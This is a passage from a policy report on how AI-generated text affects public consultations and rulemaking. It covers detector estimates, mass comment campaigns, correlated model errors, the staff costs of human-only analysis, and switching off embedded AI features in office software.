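Detectors also produced most of the other estimates. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, a commercial detector, on 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers. Two of the study's authors are among Pangram's makers. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) reports a July 2026 pilot study, partly funded by Pangram, that used the detector on about 3,000 US and Chinese government documents. *Detecting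 undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) covers the British and Swedish parliaments, using its own classifier trained on texts from before ChatGPT and LLM-written versions of them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers the public web.

| Texts | Date of texts | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers (Holzwarth and colleagues) | December 2025 | 89% | Papers with any sign of LLM help |
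| US newspaper articles (Russell and colleagues) | June to September 2025 | 9.1% | Articles flagged as wholly or partly AI-generated |
| UK written statements (Suvanto and colleagues) | January to April 2026 | 2.1% | Texts flagged when classified as a whole |
| UK written statements (Suvanto and colleagues) | January to April 2026 | 15.5% | Texts with at least one flagged paragraph |
| Swedish motions (Suvanto and colleagues) | September 2025 to April 2026 | 6.5% | Texts flagged when classified as a whole |
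| Swedish motions (Suvanto and colleagues) | September 2025 to April 2026 | 9.4% | Texts with at least one flagged paragraph |
| US government documents (Atkinson and O'Bryan) | January to April 2026 | 5% | Average share of each document's text |
| Chinese government documents (Atkinson and O'Bryan) | January to April 2026 | 7% | Average share of each document's text |
| Web pages (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*) | August 2026 | About 25% | Pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text |

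The UK estimate depends heavily on the unit of analysis, since the same statements yield 2.1% or 15.5%. Some of the 15.5% must be false alarms, because the paragraph test also flagged 2.4% of statements from 2021, before ChatGPT.

The share of articles containing AI text also varies widely by newspaper size, topic and section, which affects analysts of AI rules. AI text appeared in 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, but in 16.1% of science and technology articles. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Senators and chief executives wrote some of the flagged opinion pieces, so this source of AI text overlaps with lobbying.

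Atkinson and O'Bryan found signs of AI writing in four of their ten government sources. They found none in Federal Register documents that mention AI, or in news from the White House science office, though they had only five items from that office for 2026. The detector they used flagged 13% of the text from China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI.

The newspaper estimate is more than a year old and probably too low now. The share of web pages with AI text grew by about eight percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026.

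### Mass campaigns and expert filings

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times report, describes more than 20,000 opposing comments submitted through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". An item on the board's agenda usually draws five comments or fewer. The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent a comment and three knew nothing about the comments in their names.

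The headline goes further than the evidence. CiviClick did not answer the newspaper's questions, so it is unclear how much of the text AI wrote. Even if the five people were a random sample, three out of five is statistically compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the comments being unauthorised. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and the consultant behind the campaign says that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Environmental and health advocates have since pressed officials to investigate, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

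The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, ran all 144 comments from two proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, through Pangram for *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*. Pangram classified 131 as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. These proceedings attracted companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, not mass campaigns. The results don't contradict the Californian case, because AI is most useful to a campaign that needs volume and less useful to a lawyer filing a single brief on satellite licensing. A campaign can use AI to word every letter differently, so that simple text-matching software no longer recognises the copies.

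One of the telecoms comments came from the satellite company Embratel TVSAT. Pangram found almost no AI text in the comment's opening sections, on subjects such as foreign ownership, but a good deal in later ones on reporting duties. Claude, which wrote the think tank's post from prompts by the institute's president, inferred that people wrote the substance and used AI for the routine parts. The post mentions no attempt to ask Embratel. An analyst could use Pangram's counts, which anyone with the tool can reproduce, but should treat the inference as an LLM's guess.

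Automation can also distort a consultation without producing any prose. Black (*How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, 2026) quotes a press report on a University of Edinburgh study of an October 2023 British consultation on disposable vapes. The health department judged 76% of the 118,756 responses to be fraudulent. Almost all of these were ticked boxes opposing the planned restrictions, whereas 79.6% of the valid responses supported them. If the department had counted every response, support would have looked closer to 20%.

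Campaigns like these rely on the number of comments, so an analyst can counter them simply by recording each distinct argument once and weighing the evidence for it. Then 20,000 versions of a letter count for no more than one. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the US Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) similarly proposes counting copies as a sign of public interest but not as independent technical evidence. However, it would use AI to group the comments, which an authority could not do if it had reserved that stage for humans. No rule for analysts can stop the politicians who vote from being swayed by the number of messages they receive.

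### Contact and shared error

An analyst can almost never avoid AI-shaped sources entirely. If 9% of sources are AI-shaped and she draws 30 independently, the chance that none of them is AI-shaped is 0.91^30, or about 6%. She therefore has a 94% chance of using at least one, and on average she will use 2.7.

The chance that at least one of the 30 articles used AI depends on the share of all articles that do. It falls to 40% at the 1.7% share that Russell and colleagues found at large newspapers, and rises above 99% at the 16.1% share for science and technology articles. It also depends on whether analysts draw their sources independently, which they rarely do. If the 30 articles came from six publishers, each of which used AI for all its articles or none, the chance at a 9% share would be only 43%.

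None of these percentages measures influence. An AI-shaped source affects the analysis only if the AI chose some of its content, that choice was slanted, and the analyst relied on it for something that mattered. Suppose AI chose content in a third of AI-shaped sources, half of those were noticeably slanted, and the analyst relied on a fifth of the slanted ones for an important point. Of the 2.7 AI-shaped sources she could expect among her 30, an average of 0.09 would then be harmful (2.7 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/5). The three fractions are invented, since nobody has measured them, but they show how an analyst could have a 94% chance of encountering an AI-shaped source and a less than 10% chance of harm to her analysis.

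This calculation treats each source separately, and so misses the more serious danger. If 30 sources estimate what incident reporting would cost, averaging them removes less of the error the more their errors are correlated. For *n* estimates with equally large errors and an average correlation *r* between them, the average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, provides some values for *r*. He had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes he already knew, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. For human forecasters, he cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. With a correlation of 0.2, 30 estimates are worth about 4.4 independent ones. With 0.77, they are worth about 1.3, so 29 of the 30 add almost nothing. All three models also overestimated how often the answer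 would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging cannot remove an error that every estimate shares.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for policy sources, because the models are old and most AI-shaped documents also contain human work. The correlation also rises when an event surprises everyone, since all forecasters then err in the same direction even if they reasoned independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. An analyst therefore can't assume that two briefs are independent just because one company used ChatGPT and the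 other used Gemini.

Three AI-shaped sources that give the same wrong cost estimate can do more damage than 20 that an LLM merely proofread. The useful test is whether sources that agree had separate reasons for their conclusions, not how many sources are AI-shaped.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to have submitters disclose their use of AI. If the form had only a yes-or-no question, the developer in Lisbon would answer yes and the analyst would learn very little. It would be better to ask who organised and paid for the comment, who chose its evidence, and where each factual claim comes from. Atkinson and O'Bryan's own statement is a useful model. They write that LLMs helped with data-collection scripts, figures and drafting, but that the claims and the decisions about the analysis are theirs.

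Few people volunteer that they used AI. Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosure in any of the parliamentary texts, and Russell and colleagues found it in only seven of 200 flagged newspaper articles. Requiring disclosure would raise the rate among honest submitters, but others could lie. Staff might also discount comments from people who used AI because English is not their first language, which would be unfair and lose information.

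Tracing claims to raw data is more effective because it works regardless of who or what wrote the text. It can also reveal that several sources depend on the same study, which should then count once. But if 30 sources make ten factual claims each and each claim takes half an hour to trace, tracing them all takes 150 hours, or about four working weeks. Tracing only the ten claims that could change the choice between options takes five hours.

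Tracing cannot reveal what a source left out, and it fails when a claim has no source that analysts can check. In the AI proceedings that Tran and colleagues studied, businesses cited fewer than half as many sources as universities or civil society groups in comments of the same length. A developer that says reporting would take it 2,000 hours a year may refuse to show its records.

In an interview, the analyst can at least ask how the developer got the figure of 2,000 hours and what would reduce it. Someone who only forwarded an LLM's text will probably struggle to answer. Hearings let opponents challenge each other in public. Witnesses may read out LLM-written statements, so the unscripted questions are the valuable part. Interviews and hearings take a lot of staff time, and they favour organisations that can afford to send someone.

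Some offices restrict how people can submit material. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information stopped accepting appeals by email after staff raised concerns about long, error-filled AI submissions, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). People must now appeal by post or through a web form that limits length. Officials acknowledged that anyone could paste AI text into the form, and one worried about accessibility. Some US agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Goddard's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Screening would be risky in rulemaking, where agencies have a duty to answer significant arguments however they were written.

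Material from before 2023 contains very little LLM text, and analysts lose nothing by preferring it where it is relevant. It can show how incident reporting has worked in aviation or medicine, but it is nearly useless on what current AI models can do or how companies have responded to recent AI laws. Older material may also share the LLMs' slant, since models learned from older human writing. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT already varied by subject in a pattern similar to that of the models' errors (a correlation of 0.87), although he could compare only five subject categories.

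Finally, the analyst can grade her sources. Grading them by the probability that AI wrote them would penalise the developer in Lisbon. Peer review is also a poor criterion in this field, because 41.9% of the research citations in Tran and colleagues' comments were to preprints, which are papers that have not yet passed peer review. Excluding them would remove much of the newest evidence. It makes more sense to grade sources by how far she can check them:

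- **A:** she has examined the underlying data or original document;
- **B:** a named person has explained the method and answered her questions;
- **C:** the source cites evidence that she could find but has not checked;
- **D:** she cannot trace the claim to anything.

No important conclusion should rest on grade D alone, and sources with a common origin should count as one. The analyst should also note when commenters cite their own work. More than half of the organisations and people in the AI proceedings did so, and 38 of them made 55% of the self-citations. The main drawback of this grading is that individuals cite the least. A nurse who describes what happened when hackers shut down her hospital's computers would get a D until somebody talked to her, though she might know more about the harm than any other commenter.

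### Does relaying defeat the restriction?

A critic could argue that this effort is futile because, if LLMs chose the facts in the briefs, the papers and the foreign reports, the analyst merely relays their conclusions in her own words. Her signed attestation makes this worse by presenting an LLM's slant as independent human judgement, which leads readers to scrutinise it less. The critic could add that AI-shaped sources may not disagree enough to alert her, since the models that Spangher and colleagues tested opposed proposed rules far less often than people did. The restriction also stops her from using an LLM that might have found the original data faster. Each of these objections gets stronger as the share of AI-shaped sources grows.

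Reserving the analysis for humans can't make AI-shaped evidence independent of AI, and an attestation should not suggest that it does. The attestation should state that people did the analysis without AI assistance, and separately describe how they checked the sources.

When the analyst's sources conflict, a slant in them is unlikely to pass through her unchanged, contrary to what the objection assumes. An AI company and a consumer group can use the same LLM to write opposite comments on the incident rule, because each tells it what to argue. CiviClick's clients, for example, wanted opposition to the gas rules and got 20,000 messages opposing them. When the company says that reporting would be ruinous and the consumer group says it would cost almost nothing, the analyst has to find out why they differ. If she gives both comments to an LLM and asks which is right, the model's slant can enter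 a second time as it weighs the evidence. If she compares them herself, she will also make mistakes, but they are less likely to match the errors in her sources, so the restriction preserves an independent check.

There is little direct evidence on how well this check works. Spiro tested whether forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus moved towards LLMs' forecasts after ChatGPT's release. He found no detectable effect after accounting for new information about the events. This is consistent with skilled people keeping their own judgement when AI is widely used around them. However, the forecasts he studied from after the release were made only a few months after it, and the test had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he measured.

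Comparing sources does not help an analyst find an error that they all share. If all 30 of her sources leave out the option of a public register of incidents, no disagreement between them will alert her to the omission. She can still catch it if she wrote down her own options before reading them, as under a sequence rule, or if she asks people with opposing interests what is missing.

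## Staff, time and money

Tracing claims to their data and interviewing the people behind them takes time. At a stage reserved for humans, an analyst must also do the reading and drafting that an LLM could have done. The cost of the restriction is the difference between the cost of this work and the cost of doing it with AI, which includes the hours people need to check the AI properly. An estimate that leaves out the checking overstates the cost of the restriction.

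### How to cost a stage

For each task in a stage, the staff cost is

number of items × hours per item × number of readers × hourly pay.

The authority adds up the cost of the tasks and subtracts the total for an AI-assisted version. It then adds the cost of delay, which is the months the restriction adds multiplied by the rule's expected monthly benefit. Pay is the right measure of the extra hours only if the authority can hire people to work them. If it can't, its staff must drop other work, and the cost is the value of that work.

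In the budgets below, a staff-year is 45 weeks of 37 hours, or 1,665 hours. The hourly rate comes from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, which estimates that officials spend 75,000 days a year analysing consultation responses by hand, at a staff cost of £20 million. That is £267 a day, or about £36 an hour. An AI specialist would cost more, perhaps twice as much.

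Suppose the incident rule draws 10,000 comments, and a person needs ten minutes to read each one and record its arguments. The work would take about 1,667 hours, or one staff-year, and cost £60,000. That is plausible for a large consultation, since the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says that British departments often use outside consultants for this work and pay up to £100,000 per consultation. The Incubator is the UK government team that builds AI tools for officials, so it has some incentive to report a high figure.

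A second reader doubles the hours to 3,333, and the two readers must also settle their disagreements. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier test in which two reviewers disagreed about the exact themes of 40% of responses. If both readers spend five minutes on each disagreement, the total rises to 4,000 hours, which is 2.4 staff-years or £144,000. If the second reader read only a random tenth of the comments, this would add 167 hours and still show whether the first reader was careless.

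Few AI rules are likely to draw 10,000 comments. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments from 40 US proceedings on AI, or about 67 per proceeding. Many are long, but even at an hour each, one person could read 67 in under two weeks. Other subjects can attract far more. In *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, Silver recalls a 2017 rule on payday loans that drew over 1.4 million comments while he worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken 140 staff-years, and the CFPB needed what he calls "an army of contractors" to process them. Whether an authority can afford to read every comment without AI therefore depends mainly on whether somebody organises a mass campaign.

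### What officials have claimed

The boldest claims about drafting come from the US Transportation Department, which plans to use Gemini to write regulations. According to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, a presenter told more than 100 of the department's staff in December 2025 that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

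These figures are goals, and the demonstration gave little evidence that they could be met. The presenter typed in a topic the audience had suggested, and Gemini produced a document that resembled a proposed rule. But one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text that would have become law. The presenter expected staff to catch any invented material, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

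In Tech Policy Press, Ascher argues that checking an AI-written rule well enough to satisfy a court could take as much human oversight and judgement as an ordinary rulemaking. If so, producing the draft in 20 minutes would save very little work. Ascher's claim seems too pessimistic for a routine update to a form, but quite likely to be right for a new rule on aircraft safety.

DOGE, the cost-cutting body behind the cancelled humanities grants, assumed that repealing one section of a federal regulation takes 36 hours without AI, 30 for a lawyer and six for a policy analyst. It claimed that its "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" would cut this to 2.4 hours, a saving of 93%. According to a Washington Post report excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, the tool was supposed to examine about 200,000 regulations and help eliminate half of them. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help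 DOGE Eat Federal Regulations* states that reviewing 100,000 regulations the existing way would take 3.6 million hours. This figure is DOGE's 36 hours multiplied by 100,000, so it is not separate support for the estimate.

Silver, who spent more than 12 years at the CFPB, strongly doubts the 36 hours, which are supposed to cover the entire process from first proposal to final decision. He helped write a rule on how lenders may pay their loan officers, which took seven lawyers and economists over a year of nearly full-time work, or roughly 11,700 hours.

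Silver accepts that a much smaller team could repeal the rule, and his rule may have been bigger than DOGE's typical section. But even if the repeal took only a twentieth of the original effort, or about 580 hours, and the tool still saved the 33.6 hours that DOGE expected, the saving would be 6% instead of 93%. DOGE's percentage is therefore no more reliable than its guess about how long the work takes people.

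Mistakes would reduce the saving further. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, and that an employee of the housing department said it had made several errors. Somebody has to find and correct such errors, or defend them in court.

### What trials have measured

British evaluations provide better evidence, because they recorded what officials did with AI tools. One of the tools, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations. It generates a list of themes for each question, then assigns each response to one or more of them. Officials can correct its output at both steps.

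Makinson and colleagues, who work for the government team that built Consult, evaluated it on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures. The software logged how long six reviewers spent checking the themes assigned to each response. The median was 23 seconds, and the reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses.

The 23-second figure excludes the work done before the sorting began, when four officials had to agree on the list of themes. This took several rounds and was so demanding that the evaluators thought it unsustainable for future consultations. The responses were also short. Even those that took more than a minute to check averaged only 138 words, whereas a company's comment on an AI rule can be many pages long. And the reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, so automation bias may account for some of their agreement with it.

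Consult also often missed themes that were not on its list. It marked a response as containing some other theme 47 times, while the reviewers did so 793 times. The reviewers did this by mistake in some cases, and they later found that an earlier, longer list from Consult had included most of the missing themes. But an argument that few people make can still matter most for a rule.

The government reports that in a 2025 review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts checked the results in 22 hours. That is 1.6 seconds of checking per response, so the experts can't have checked every one. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, says it compared the tool with people on a sample of responses. Its policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups, so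 the 24 hours of sorting and checking exclude the submissions that probably took the most time to read.

The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed themes and wrongly added ones. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. Consult seems to sort short responses about as consistently as people do.

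A planning tool produced an even larger saving. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the UK housing ministry (MHCLG), reports that a pilot cut the time for analysing responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Those 16 minutes can hardly include a person checking the summaries against the responses.

Savings from general office assistants are much smaller. Microsoft 365 Copilot adds an LLM to programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave it to 20,000 officials, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). That evaluation compared 1,716 users in the department with 2,535 colleagues without a licence, adjusted for differences such as grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated a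 saving of 19 minutes a day, or about 4% of a working day. Both figures rely on staff's own reports of their time, and many users had volunteered for the trial.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) asked staff to record each use of Copilot for a week, and about 300 did. The evaluators counted the time as lost if nobody used the output, or if the person did the task only because Copilot was available. This lowered the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6. Copilot saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document and 0.8 on summarising research.

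The department found no evidence that these savings had made it more productive. When researchers watched small groups do set tasks, those with Copilot wrote summaries faster and better but analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. Staff in legal and policy roles, which are the closest to rulemaking, found Copilot less suitable for their work than other staff did.

Both departments' trials had ended by March 2025, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the trials' results are a reasonable lower limit for what an office could save today. The Transportation Department's figure of 80% to 90% can serve as an upper limit.

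### Two budgets that include checking

An authority that used AI on the 10,000 comments could check the work in four ways. Four officials would spend three days agreeing on the themes. Someone would spend one minute per comment checking how the tool had sorted it. People would read the 1,000 most substantial comments in full. They would also sort 500 random comments without seeing the tool's answers, to measure its error rate. The one-minute figure is based on the Scottish median, with extra time for longer comments. The other times are assumptions.

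| Method | Hours | Cost at £36 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| People only, one reader | 1,667 | £60,000 |
| People only, two readers who settle disagreements | 4,000 | £144,000 |
| AI with the four checks | 506 | £18,000 |
| AI with the four checks, at three minutes per comment instead of one | 839 | £30,000 |

Using AI, with its output properly checked, would save about 70% of one reader's time, or 50% if each check took three minutes. Avoiding AI would therefore cost the authority between £30,000 and £42,000 for one reader. The tool's running costs would be negligible.

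An impact assessment has fewer items, but each takes longer. The budget below is for the incident rule, and all the hours for people working without AI are illustrative. The third column subtracts the time savings per task that the Department for Business and Trade measured. The fourth generously assumes that AI removes 80% of the work of searching, summarising, calculating and drafting, then adds 160 hours of checks. People spend those hours rereading the 20 most important sources (60 hours), testing the calculations (40), searching separately for missing evidence (30) and tracing 60 claims to their origin (30).

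| Task | People only | AI, savings as measured | AI, 80% saving plus checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 searches for evidence, 2 hours each | 60 | 39 | 12 |
| 60 sources to summarise, 3 hours each | 180 | 132 | 36 |
| 20 calculations, 8 hours each | 160 | 148 | 32 |
| 20 parts to draft, 8 hours each | 160 | 134 | 32 |
| 15 interviews, 6 hours each | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Choosing options and effects to count | 80 | 80 | 80 |
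| Review by a second analyst | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Revision after objections | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Extra checks on AI | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| **Total hours** | **950** | **843** | **662** |

On these assumptions, doing the assessment without AI takes between 107 and 288 extra hours, or 11% to 30% of the total. At a specialist's rate of £72 an hour, the extra hours cost about £8,000 to £21,000. Using the Department for Work and Pensions' figure of 19 minutes a day, it would take only about 41 extra hours.

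The third column may understate the time needed with AI. The diary times include only the checking that staff chose to do, and the evaluators found that staff checked inconsistently. If the authority added the same 160 hours of checks to that column, the total would be 1,003 hours, and using Copilot would have taken longer than working without it.

In the fourth column, an office that skipped the checks would finish in 502 hours. Much of the extra time that a human-only assessment appears to need is therefore time for careful work, which a responsible authority would have to do in some form anyway. But if AI became reliable enough to need only 40 hours of checks, the gap between the methods would grow from 288 hours to 408. An authority should redo these calculations every year using its own timesheets. It should also add the cost of enforcing the restriction, which neither budget includes.

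### Who can afford it

The EU has one of the largest teams working on AI rules. The European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 staff in summer 2026.

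Those 71 people work about 118,000 hours a year. The human-only impact assessment would take 0.8% of that time, and having two people read 10,000 comments would take 3.4%. The AI Office could do both for one rule, but several large rules in the same year would strain it.

The hours would come out of other duties. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists both helping with secondary legislation and investigating breaches of the AI Act among a legal officer's possible tasks. An officer who spent an extra 288 hours on an assessment would lose almost eight weeks of investigating.

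Hiring more people is slow. The Commission expects to recruit about 40 contract staff for enforcement in 2027 if the budget allows. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes how hard it is to find specialists who are EU citizens and willing to move to Brussels. When suitable people are scarce, a larger salary budget may not produce the extra staff hours.

The UK's AI Security Institute is bigger, with about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. But it studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act for it to implement. Its experts could help a ministry with a human-only assessment, for instance by estimating how often AI systems are likely to cause serious incidents.

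The equivalent body in the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), has much less capacity. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. CyberScoop reports that the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has shed more than 700 positions since early 2025. An organisation that is losing its experts would find it hard to meet a human-only requirement.

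The burden would be heavier for small countries because an impact assessment takes about as long for a country of one million people as for one of 80 million. A ministry with three officials working on AI has about 5,000 staff hours a year for that work. The 950-hour assessment would take 19% of those hours, and two readers for 10,000 comments would take 80%, though a small country would probably receive fewer comments.

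Several small countries considering similar rules could share one human-only assessment. If five of them split the 950 hours equally, each would contribute 190 hours, plus some time to adapt the results to its own economy. Any mistakes in the assessment would affect all of them, so each should still write its own list of options.

A legislator's office may have nobody to spare. If an aide who covers every subject from farming to pensions cannot use an LLM to analyse an AI bill, she may accept a lobbyist's analysis instead. A central research service could do one human-only assessment of an important bill for all members, which would take the same 950 hours however many of them read it.

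Companies would remain free to use AI, so a campaign could generate another 10,000 comments for very little money, while reading them all would take one member of the authority's staff a year. The 20,000 messages that the software company organised against California's gas rules could have occupied two readers for a year. An authority can reduce this work by reading only a random sample of a campaign's letters, but a sample can miss the one that contains new evidence.

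The water review suggests that staff could sensibly read individual responses in full and sample those from organised campaigns. Campaigns supplied 48,345 of its 50,114 responses, or 96%. At ten minutes each, reading every response would have taken five staff-years, but reading the 1,769 from outside the campaigns would have taken about 295 hours. The actual time for those would have been longer, because the questionnaire had 73 questions and some organisations sent long documents. Still, a few people could have read them without AI in a couple of months.

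### Delay

How long a rule takes depends on how many people work on it at once, as well as on total staff-hours. Five readers would finish the 10,000 comments in nine weeks without AI and in just under three weeks with AI and the four checks, so the restriction would delay the rule by about six weeks.

Suppose the incident rule would prevent £1 million of damage a year, because hospitals would hear sooner about attacks like the one in the example. A six-week delay would then cost about £120,000, far more than the £42,000 in extra pay. If the authority used ten readers instead, the total hours would stay about the same, apart from training the new ones, but the delay would fall to about three weeks and cost about £60,000. An authority that reserves a large stage for people should therefore assign many of them for a short time, if it can find them.

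Six weeks is also a small part of most rulemakings. Silver writes that a US rule can take a decade or more to develop and bring into effect, partly because the law requires so many steps and documents. Removing the LLM from one stage would rarely be the main reason a rule was late. AI rules may be an exception if a government is racing to respond to a new danger, but it could then suspend the restriction and repeat the reserved stage later.

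Working fast can also cause delays. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy after sixteen days and expects the new version to reach Cabinet about eleven months after the withdrawal. Checking the draft's 67 references would have taken perhaps a week.

If a proposed rule would do more harm than good, delaying it saves money and gives opponents more time to explain the harm. Since nobody knows in advance which rules are good, an authority should calculate the cost of delay for a range of possible net benefits, including negative ones.

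### Keeping skills

The saving from AI may come with a decline in the staff's skills. An official who no longer reads comments or builds cost estimates gets less practice at both, and may become worse at spotting an LLM's mistakes. If that happened across a whole office, the checks in the two budgets would catch fewer mistakes each year while costing the same.

The British trials provide only hints of this. Some staff at the Department for Work and Pensions worried about becoming dependent on AI, and many said that Copilot reduced their mental effort. That could free them for harder thinking or give them less practice at it. Neither that department's evaluation nor the one at the Department for Business and Trade was designed to test whether people who had used Copilot for months did worse without it.

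The Scottish reviewers came to rely more on Consult as they used it. They concluded that they should have trusted its original themes more, and they wanted to stop checking every response, though they were not yet ready to stop checking altogether. This was reasonable, given how well the tool had done. But reviewers who check only a sample will know less about what the public wrote and will find it harder to notice a missing theme.

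Silver points out that staff often remember why an agency rejected an option or what unexpected effects a rule had, and that an LLM can't learn this if nobody wrote it down. Staff gain this knowledge by working on rules, so they may stop gaining it if their office hands that work to AI.

Using AI builds skills, which is another reason to keep a restriction narrow. Silver thinks regulators who use AI will become more comfortable with it and better able to deal with the problems it raises.

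An agency can lose skills faster through staff departures than through the use of software. When more than 100 lawyers left the Transportation Department, it lost their experience, regardless of the tools their successors use. A human-only stage can help train replacements, but only if experienced colleagues are still there to teach them.

An authority that mainly wants to preserve skills needn't ban AI from every assessment. It could have each analyst take part in one human-only assessment a year, with a different person leading it each time. In the budget above, this would take at most 288 extra hours a year, or about a sixth of one person's time. That is a modest amount of work to keep the office able to operate when an AI system is unavailable or under suspicion. It is worthwhile only if the analysts stay, and the AI Office's new contracts initially last one year, with extensions up to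 six.

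## Enforcing the restriction when AI is built into office software

Neither of the budgets for the incident rule included enforcement. An analyst may use AI by accident, because her email program summarises a message before she opens it, or she may secretly consult a chatbot. Technical controls can prevent most accidental use, but they do much less to prevent deliberate use, because an analyst can use a chatbot on her own phone. The authority therefore also needs records, questions and penalties. The evidence on all these measures is thin. It comes from two parliaments, the European Commission and ICML, none of which was trying to keep AI out of the analysis of AI rules.

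### Switching off features on official devices

In February 2026, the European Parliament's IT department disabled AI features on the laptops, tablets and other devices it manages for members. Calendars, email and other everyday applications kept working. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*, which relies on internal messages seen by Politico, lists email summaries and document drafting among the disabled features. OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns*, an incident monitor entry whose summary is labelled as AI-generated, also lists virtual assistants and records no actual harm. A large public body can evidently turn off embedded AI features without giving up ordinary office software, but nobody appears to have published a test of how completely the switch-off worked.

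The Parliament did this for data security. Its support desk had found that some features sent data to outside servers for tasks the device could have done itself, and it did not yet know how much data they sent. Officials said the measure was temporary and would last until the IT department had established what data the features shared and whether the devices could process it locally. A feature that ran entirely on a member's laptop might therefore pass the Parliament's test, although its summaries could be just as slanted as those from a data centre.

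*The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), the European Research Council's guidelines for reviewers of its grant applications, treats confidentiality and delegation as separate concerns. Confidentiality rules out uploading a proposal to ChatGPT. The ban on delegating the evaluation rules out asking for a summary to save time, even from a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer and discloses nothing. An authority that copies the Parliament's approach should likewise decide which features to disable by what they do, regardless of where they process the data.

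Switching off AI features mainly helps honest analysts, because they can't be swayed by summaries they never see. It does not remove the generated answers on search pages, which come from the search company's website, so the authority would have to block those separately or choose another search engine. It also has no effect on personal phones. An analyst can photograph a page of a company's comment and have a chatbot summarise it without leaving a trace on her official laptop.

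Disabled features can also come back. A software update may add an AI function under a new name that the old setting does not cover, or restore a default that the IT department had changed. The Parliament's support desk was cautious partly because these features keep changing. An authority could delay updates on the analysts' machines until somebody has tested them, but it can't delay security fixes for long. A simple test is for a technician to open a long email, a report and a search page on an updated machine and look for summaries, suggestions or generated text. The machine should have the same settings as the analysts' own, since suppliers may release a feature to some customers before others.

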